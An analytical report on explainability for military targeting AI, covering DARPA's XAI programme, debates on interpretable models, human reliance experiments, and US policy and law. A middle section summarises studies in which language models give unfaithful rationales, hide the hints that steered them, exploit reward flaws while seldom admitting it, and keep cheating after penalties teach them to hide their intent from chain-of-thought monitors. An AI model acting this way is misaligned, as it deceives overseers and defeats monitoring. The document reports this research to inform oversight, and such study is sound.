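Much of this work has a military origin. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented a new programme from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prospective contractors that August. Work began in May 2017 and was to last four years. Eleven teams developed methods, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. One of the questions DARPA wanted users to be able to answer was "Why not something else?", which requires contrasting the system's choice with an alternative.

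Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or adds a component that generates explanations.
- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something more structured, such as a list of rules or a causal model.
- **Model induction** experiments on a finished network from outside and infers a simpler model that behaves similarly. LIME is the example they give.

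Some teams combined these approaches. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, looked inside networks for concepts that users had defined, then added and removed those concepts to see how the output changed. It built a causal model from the results and used it to write a short narrative for the user. The method resembles activation patching with a written report at the end. Because it intervenes on the network, its explanation is more likely to be faithful than a description of the inputs.

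Some versions of these strategies are less closely tied to the network. Gunning and Aha suggest that developers could adapt image-captioning methods to train a second network to write explanations, without identifying the features that the original network used. Such a network might learn to write what a person would say about the picture. At Raytheon, Stramandinoli and colleagues trained a second network as a stand-in, to count aircraft engines in satellite pictures, and applied Grad-CAM to it. Many heat maps covered the wings, tail and engines, but others highlighted the edge of the picture and almost missed the aircraft. Even a sensible map applied only to the stand-in, which could have relied on different features from the network an analyst was using.

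In a 2021 retrospective on the programme, David Gunning and colleagues concluded that there was no universal solution because different users need different kinds of explanation. Much of what they learned was about users' reactions more than the networks. The teams' software went into a public toolkit. Faithfulness remained a problem, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, on a later Air Force-funded project, says that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

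### Whether readable models are less accurate

DARPA assumed that people would have to give up some accuracy to get an explanation. Gunning and Aha describe an apparent "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. They illustrate it with a "notional" graph, meaning one that does not plot measurements, on which neural networks are the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees are the least accurate and most explainable.

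In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized that graph for having no numbers on its axes and no dataset behind it. Where the inputs are already meaningful, as in a table of medical or criminal records, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. For instance, a short list of rules based on age and criminal history predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that may use more than 130 factors.

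Rudin also had a general reason to expect this. If many different models fit the same data almost equally well, some of them are probably simple. The experiments on underspecification support the premise, but they don't show that any of the equally accurate networks is readable. Rudin added that a readable model lets its developers notice and correct mistakes in the data, which may make the final system more accurate than an opaque one.

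Rudin also criticises explanations produced afterwards. A simple model that agreed with the network on every input would make the network unnecessary, so an approximate explanation must be wrong somewhere. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for a photograph of a husky looked much the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the first would probably have found it convincing, even though it gave no reason to prefer one label to the other.

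Espinosa Zarlenga makes the opposing case for models based on concepts. People can rarely list every concept a task requires, and a model without a concept for "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. Developers who prevent all leakage may get a readable model that is too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends some leakage as benign and proposes training the model to give the right answer even when people have set all its concepts by hand. The aim is to keep both accuracy and the ability to correct a concept.

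That trade-off may suit a user who mainly wants to correct the model, but it is less satisfactory for one who wants to know why A beat B. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concept scores won't fully reveal the reasoning, and replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions. That is true of unlisted features, but a model with strict yes-or-no concepts at least shows everything its second stage used, even if its answer is wrong.

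Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that how much accuracy a readable model loses depends largely on its list of concepts. In tests by Alshami and colleagues, bird attributes described the species well enough that strict concepts barely reduced accuracy, while the few part labels in PartImageNet led to a loss of 67 percentage points. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise argues that the chosen concepts limit how far a better design can ease the trade-off. Better training can still help. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises surplus information in the concept scores and reports less leakage and higher accuracy than existing methods, including when the researchers removed many of the concepts.

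To use this approach for targeting, a developer would have to write the list of concepts before seeing the cases. The developer could check whether the list was complete by giving a model the true concepts and measuring its accuracy, as Alshami and colleagues did. This test is feasible for naming vehicles in pictures, but hard for ranking one option above another, because the right answer may be unknown.

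### Rationales written by language models

A language model can produce a reason without any list of concepts. Agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, usually run on language models and have begun to appear in targeting. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on one such tool and on persistent concerns about the power and governance of software agents. An agent that proposes an option can easily add a rationale, a written account of its reasons.

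If a separate network did the ranking, the agent may have no more information about the ranking than the operator does. A language model shown the screen for the first invented network might well make the same mistake the operator is likely to make, and write that A came first because of its outline match, which that network did not use. The agent would have to test the ranking network, as an engineer would, to write a faithful rationale.

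A language model that made the choice itself may explain it no more reliably. It produces text one short piece at a time, each the result of a long internal calculation. Training rewards it for text that resembles its examples or that people rate highly. Nobody ordinarily checks its rationales against the calculation, because nobody has a readable record of it. Once "A" is in the text, the model can continue with the sort of sentences that usually follow such a choice.

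Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel routes, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives the right answer, but the model hadn't used it.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text has a better chance of being faithful because the model takes it as input when producing the answer, so it can affect the result. But the input also still includes the question, so information can pass from the question to the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

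### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for such hidden influences by planting one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

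The explanations changed to fit the answer. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, it correctly connected the phrase with the 18-yard box in football, but with the bias it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to another sport and called the sentence implausible. Someone who saw only the second explanation could have spotted the factual error, but not that the bias had caused it.

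Those models are now old. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The experiment had four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a user's opinion, a note in the file's metadata or a message that reveals the answer through unauthorised access.
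3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its chain of thought mentions relying on the hint.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate honesty. The researchers also trained models in settings where a planted flaw let them earn a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

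Reasoning models seem to mention the influence of hints more often than models without reasoning training. In another 2025 study, James Chua and Owain Evans used cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the cue changed the answer, R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. R1 scored 59% in this study and 39% in the other, so the result probably depends heavily on the choice of hints and on what the researchers count as a mention.

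All these experiments used civilian questions, mostly exam-style ones. In a military setting, an agent might find a message in its files showing that a commander favours A, switch from B to A, and then justify the choice by sensor quality. An operator who read that rationale would have no reason to look for the message.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used no planted hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. An engineer could test a targeting agent the same way by asking it to compare option A with option B, and then B with A. A contradiction would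 show that something other than the stated reasons influenced its choice. Consistent answers would give some confidence in the ranking, but the agent could still give the same false reason both times.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The hints in most of these experiments were easy to use, so the models didn't need to write about them. In August 2025, the research organisation METR repeated the test with clues that took work to decipher, and the models nearly always showed that work in their chains of thought. That year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly argued that a chain of thought is far more informative when the model needs it to compute the answer than when it only rationalises the answer.

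Models may have less need to write out their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do so for problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for earlier models. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link this ability to better performance in the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text. They expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. A current model can probably easily compare a few sensor readings and choose between two options without writing anything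 down.

Developers can't fix the problem just by rewarding rationales that look acceptable. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating.

A rationale is still useful as a claim to test. If an agent writes that it preferred A because of the outline, an engineer can lower the outline match, run the agent again and see whether it still recommends A. If the choice came from the first invented network, A would still come first and the rationale would be wrong. Testing one stated reason takes one extra run, but a language model would need several because it may phrase its answer differently each time. The test can't reveal a reason that the agent left out.

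## Whether explanations help the people who approve the choice

An officer who has to approve or reject a recommendation can approve a wrong one or reject a right one. An explanation could make either mistake less likely. The officer could also learn from it when the system tends to fail, which would help with later recommendations. Even a faithful explanation may do none of these things, so researchers have to test explanations on people as well as on networks.

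People have died after operators trusted an automated system too much, and also after they trusted it too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to them, and so did a habit of defaulting to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite mistake aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988. According to the paper, the American warship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

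Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on automation, and algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence in its favour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

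An explanation can make people agree with a program more often without improving that ability. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how finely an interface broke down an AI's advice and whether it added a written explanation. The first two rows below give its results for a plainer and a richer interface. The other two follow by arithmetic, if overriding wrong advice counts as a correct decision:

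| | Plainer interface | Richer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions, if 75% of the advice is right (as in the experiment) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Correct decisions, if 50% of the advice is right | 55.8% | 56.4% |

The richer interface led to more correct decisions mainly because the advice was usually right. People who followed every recommendation would have done even better, making the correct decision 75% of the time, and would not have needed an explanation.

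### Feeling informed

Developers often ask users whether an explanation was useful, as Luss and colleagues did in their surveys, but the answers are a poor measure of whether people decide better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a difficult question alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then slipped to 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence rose during the experiment, although the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The sample was small, apparently about 27 people.

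Trust can be just as misleading. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### What people learned from a contrast

Most explanations in such experiments give reasons for the program's choice without comparing it with an alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested whether a comparison works better. They recruited 800 American adults online and analysed the results of 628, after excluding those who seemed inattentive or had misunderstood the task.

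Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who enjoys group and indoor activities. The AI suggested pilates for her. The contrastive explanation added that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that Natalie could do it indoors and in a group.

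To choose the foil, the researchers had to predict what a person would have answered without help. They first scored every exercise for every character with a weighted sum:

score = w · g(character, exercise)

Here g is a list of numbers measuring how well the exercise fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is a list of weights. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the rankings of an expert in kinesiology (the study of human movement) and another to the unaided choices of laypeople. The foil was the exercise, other than the AI's choice, that scored highest under the laypeople's weights.

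The software then compared the two exercises on each measure, c, using the expert's weights:

difference on c = w_c · g_c(character, AI's choice) − w_c · g_c(character, foil)

A positive difference counted in favour of the AI's choice and a negative one in favour of the foil. Measures on which the two options tied dropped out, as radar clarity does in the invented network. The language model GPT-4 turned the remaining differences into sentences.

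Participants completed five tasks alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The last five measured how much skill they had gained. The AI was a simulation that made the expert's choice in 71.4% of the assisted tasks and a plausible wrong choice in the rest. The skill scores below take into account how well people did on the first five tasks:

| Group | Correct in the final five tasks | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
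|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, shown afterwards | 43% | 59% |

The predicted foil produced significantly more learning than the one-sided explanation. Its advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant, perhaps because even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable choice. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking learned more from the predicted foil than those who scored low did.

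The contrastive explanation did not improve people's decisions while they had AI support. Their accuracy was 56% with the predicted foil and 58% with the one-sided explanation, and the difference was not significant. It also did not help them catch errors. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI support were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for participants without it on the same kind of task.

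Part of the reason may be how the researchers built the wrong suggestions. The foil in those cases was usually an even worse choice, so the comparison made the AI's suggestion look good. The explanations of wrong suggestions were also unfaithful, because the software picked the exercise using the laypeople's weights but explained it using the expert's. A faithful contrast might have exposed more errors, but this experiment could not test that.

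Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how competent they felt. Their answers did not correlate with how much they had learned, and the one-sided group felt about as competent as the group with the predicted foil. People who felt more connected to the AI, which the study measured partly by trust, were more accurate overall but also followed more of its wrong advice.

The experiment used ordinary adults, one civilian task and a test immediately afterwards. It measured how well people chose exercises, not whether they could tell when a program would fail. An officer who became better at judging options might eventually catch more errors, but nobody has shown that this kind of training lasts or carries over to military work.

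### When reasons make wrong advice convincing

Written explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI more often when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but the result fits the pattern in the other experiments.

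Explanations sometimes help. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several studies in which they raised accuracy or led to more appropriate reliance. It also reports that the type of explanation matters. In a stock-trading task, people over-relied on a confident but mistaken AI more often when its explanations used examples than when they used features or rules.

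An explanation is most likely to help when the reader can check it and it would reveal an error in the program. An operator who reads that the invented network put A first because of the ground has good reason to doubt the recommendation. If the operator reads an unfaithful rationale about A's matching outline, checking the outline will only make the operator more likely to approve.

Access to the evidence may be as important as the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested 208 people on checking facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. This correlation does not prove that evidence made anyone more careful, since careful people may simply prefer evidence.

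### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security task, but it did not test explanations. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

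People least familiar with AI changed their answer after its advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer, they estimated the chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The estimates adjust for performance in practice rounds because the cadets were much better at the task. Military training may explain the remaining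 gap, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 easier rounds in which they would be expected to receive any advice from the AI, so it seems to include people who kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it.

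*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, studied Israeli military personnel in two experiments with 2,015 participants. The experiments used a replica of a real targeting system and included explanations. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

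The added detail may not have explained the system's reasoning. Schneier (2026) reprinted the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and a reader commented that the second experiment gave participants three points of source data for each strike. If so, participants saw some of the evidence but not how the program had combined it. The main result also concerns willingness to approve strikes. The extra approvals would be an improvement if the recommendations were correct, but people might have approved wrong ones just as readily.

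Intelligence analysts have received less attention. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) studied cybersecurity analysts, a close civilian parallel, and found that the style of an explanation affected accuracy, workload and how well trust matched performance. It recommends explanations that experienced analysts can manipulate, such as counterfactuals.

### Explaining afterwards and informing in real time

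Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of complex situations, distinguishes explainability from transparency. *Explainable and Transparent AI* (Endsley, 2019) describes explainability as often looking back at why a system did something, separately from its normal output. Transparency is part of the operator's display and works in real time. It covers what the system is doing, what information it has, how well it is working, what it will do next and whether it can handle the conditions ahead.

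One of Endsley's examples is the Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliner, whose MCAS software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. A working alert that two sensors disagreed would have warned the pilots while they could still act. An explanation of how MCAS had reached its decision would have been more useful to investigators than to the pilots.

The display for option A could likewise warn the operator that the ground looks unlike the training images, that two sensors give conflicting readings, or that the latest image is an hour old. Each warning gives the operator a reason to check before approving, though none explains why the network chose A over B.

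The distinction is less sharp in practice, because Endsley's list of what operators need includes the logic behind a system's behaviour. A transparent display may therefore contain a short explanation, and some evidence supports including one. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which a software agent gave people advice. Showing people the agent's reasoning increased correct use of the advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the agent's uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Unlike the richer interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, this display helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice.

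### What someone can read in the time available

The contrastive explanation for Natalie is about 70 words long. At a typical 240 words a minute, it takes about 18 seconds to read, not counting time to check it. Participants in the aircraft experiments had at most ten seconds for their first identification.

The time available for real targeting decisions is less certain. Another reader of Schneier's post quotes the Israeli study, which cites reports that operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues consider early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike "likely incorrect". In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote the American admiral Brad Cooper, who said that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. He was describing the whole process, so his statement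 doesn't show how long a person spends on a decision.

The time reviewers have for each target depends heavily on staffing. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work would have more than 14 minutes, enough to read an explanation and look at some of the evidence. If a system produces recommendations faster, an armed force needs more reviewers to keep that time from shrinking.

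People tend to rely on AI more when they are short of time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) studied 28 people doing a pathology task and found that an average measure of their reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. Relying more on AI is harmless if its advice is right, but *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure also made people less accurate and worse at using advice appropriately.

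The National Academies committee concluded that detailed explanations are generally unsuitable when workload is high. It expected them to help mainly before a decision, when there is time, or in a review afterwards, by improving people's understanding of the system for next time. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* suggests recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting. Reviewers could then check whether anyone had read them, but couldn't tell from the record if they were understood.

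### Predictable systems and practised teams

These limits support the view that explanations are mainly for engineers, and that operators need a predictable system and practice using it. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's review tended towards the same view. An operator who has seen a program fail repeatedly on unfamiliar ground may recognise the danger quickly without reading an explanation.

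The cadets' results fit this view but do not establish it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Considering a test record is generally sensible, but it could not help in this experiment because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

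Predictability is also hard to maintain. Endsley points out that developers may update learning systems every day, week or month, so operators can't "just train once and be done". A system that behaves predictably in exercises can still fail under new conditions, as the Air Force's target-recognition program did. According to the National Academies report, some researchers want more information on the display because operators' knowledge will often be out of date. Others think operators will be too busy to use it, and would put the effort into training, briefings and reviews.

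Engineers' explanations can make a system more predictable for operators. If patching or counterfactuals show that version 2.3 relies on the ground, instructors can teach operators to distrust its recommendations on unfamiliar terrain. Operators would then need only that rule and a warning on the display, not an explanation of every recommendation. The engineers would have to repeat their tests after every update.

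Training is also harder when a system is very accurate, because operators rarely see it fail and get little practice in noticing when it does. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Instructors can give operators practice in noticing failures by planting wrong recommendations in exercises. They can then measure how many of these the operators catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. Running the same exercise with and without explanations would also show whether the explanations help.

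## What law and military policy require

An armed force may have to explain its software's recommendations even if explanations do little to help the officers who approve them. No treaty on armed conflict has a rule about explaining software. Several military policies mention explanation, but most of their wording concerns how developers build and document a system. An armed force could meet nearly all of these policies' terms without establishing why a network ranked one option above another.

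### What the policies ask for

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In February 2020, the department also adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar principle called "Explainability and Traceability". The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it.

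| Text | What it asks for | Would stored records be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, on technology | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain | No, but the explanation can be of the technology in general |
| Directive 3000.09, on the display | An interface that trained operators readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status | Yes, if the display is clear |
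| Pentagon's "traceable" principle | Staff who understand the technology, and methods, data sources and design documents they can audit | Yes, if the staff also understand the system |
| NATO's "Explainability and Traceability" | Applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through reviews | Probably, depending on what "appropriately" means |
| Political Declaration | Methods, data and documents that defence personnel can audit, and users who understand the system's limits | Yes, together with training |

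The directive comes closest to requiring a reason. It calls for a system's technology and data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read literally, this applies to the technology and its data, not to each output. An engineer could explain that the first invented network computes two scores from four readings, and describe the pictures used to train it, without knowing that the ground determined the output in a particular case. The wording is also "explainable by" rather than "explainable to", so it may be enough that a developer can give the explanation, even if the operator never hears it. The directive requires only "appropriate" technologies of this kind, given the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

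The directive does not define "explainable", so an official could also read it more strictly. If nobody can account for a network's choices, the official could reasonably conclude that nobody can explain the technology either, and refuse to approve it until engineers have run counterfactual or patching tests.

Its requirement for the display is easier to meet. Its example of an understandable interface clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The screen for option A could do that and still lead the operator to attribute the network's choice to the outline match, which the network did not use.

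The directive relies more on testing. It requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and senior officials may have to approve an autonomous weapon again after a substantial change to its algorithms. These safeguards are useful, but the ground network could pass such trials if they all took place on familiar terrain.

The Pentagon's "traceable" principle is broader than the ability to link one output to its inputs and model version. It mainly concerns what staff understand and how developers documented their work. A program with excellent design documents could arguably satisfy it without recording which model version produced a given recommendation. NATO's principle groups explainability and traceability together without defining either separately. It describes ways to achieve both, such as review procedures and validation, which would normally examine a system as a whole.

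The Political Declaration says that people who use or approve the use of military AI should understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. It does not mention explainability. If engineers know that a network relies on the ground, they should teach users about that limitation, but the declaration does not tell engineers to look for it.

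### Whether software that only recommends is covered

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes other systems. A weapon that identifies or prioritises targets for an operator counts as semi-autonomous. A ranking network built into a missile system would therefore fall under the directive, but the same network in separate planning software probably would not. The Pentagon's ethical principles apply to its AI generally, including software such as Maven, whether or not the directive does.

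Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points to the same gap, arguing that it is unclear how the directive's definitions would classify AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

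On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the revision keeps the word "explainable", drops it or extends it to decision-support systems.

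### The proposals in Congress

Congress took up military AI at about the same time. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes the interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy, including an order that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models.

The most detailed wording on explanation is in a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It covers autonomous weapons and any other "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates, which would seem to include recommendation software. Two of its design requirements concern what it calls "decision logic":

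- The system must give operators enough information about its status and decision logic to understand, oversee and control its behaviour.
- The system must keep records of target selection data, decision logic and the operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after an attack.

Both requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill does not define "decision logic". For a rule-based program such as MYCIN, decision logic would have meant the rules it had run. For a neural network, it could mean the weights, a set of attributions or a sentence written by a language model. A file of weights might satisfy the second requirement if investigators could rerun the network later, but it could not satisfy the first, because an operator learns nothing from millions of numbers. If Congress passed this wording unchanged, the Pentagon would have to decide what counts as decision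 logic, and could argue that a fuller explanation was not practicable.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Liang reports that the draft mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The draft would require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and would have the Pentagon's testing office check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might struggle to do more than basic tests.

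The House committee's version is less specific about records but clearer about which systems it covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision on AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The provision names target development and engagement recommendations, and would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for such systems. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called this a "big change". He said conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, whose disagreements act as a check, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. Guidelines alone would not make those decisions easier to understand. They could require explanations, but the provision leaves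 the guidelines' content largely to the Pentagon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reported that the House and Senate each released a version that day. The final wording on AI may therefore differ from the summer's drafts, and none of these texts was law yet.

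### The legal argument for reasons

In *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), the law professor Scott Sullivan argues, without appealing to any AI policy, that three long-standing rules of the law of armed conflict presuppose that the people who apply them have access to the reasons for a decision. If he is right, a state that relies on an unexplained network risks breaking the law even though no rule mentions networks.

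The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An officer who attacks A must therefore believe, on reasonable grounds, that A is a military objective. Suppose the officer's only evidence is a network's label, and the network based that label on the ground around A. The officer's belief would then rest on a fact that has no proper bearing on what A is, and the officer could not know this.

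The argument is weaker when the officer has other evidence. If a clear picture and an intercepted message both identify A, the officer has reasons to believe that A is a military objective, whatever caused the network's score. Distinction requires a justification for attacking A, and an explanation of the network matters only as far as that justification depends on the network. In practice it may depend heavily on the network, because an officer with a minute or two for each recommendation is unlikely to build a separate case for attacking.

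Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Someone has to weigh one against the other, which is difficult if software has already combined them. Suppose a program scores each targeting option by subtracting estimated civilian harm from estimated military advantage. Option A gets 9 − 5 = 4 and option B gets 4 − 1 = 3. A screen that shows only the totals puts A slightly ahead and hides that its estimated harm is five times B's. The subtraction also builds in a judgement about how much harm a given advantage is worth, which the law leaves to a person.

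Here, better records would solve much of the problem. If the program displayed the 9, the 5, the 4 and the 1 separately, the officer could weigh them without an explanation of any network. But if a neural network produced the estimate of 5, the officer might still need to know whether it had counted the people in a nearby building or had based the number on something irrelevant.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and to take feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians. To verify a recommendation efficiently, an officer needs to know where it is likely to be wrong. If an explanation showed that the network ranked A first because of the ground, the officer would know to check the object's outline. A probability of 55% alone would not help the officer decide what to check. Feasibility also changes with technology. If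 an engineer could get a reliable counterfactual in five seconds, it would be harder to argue that checking one was infeasible. At present, producing a faithful explanation of a large network can take hours, and may not be possible.

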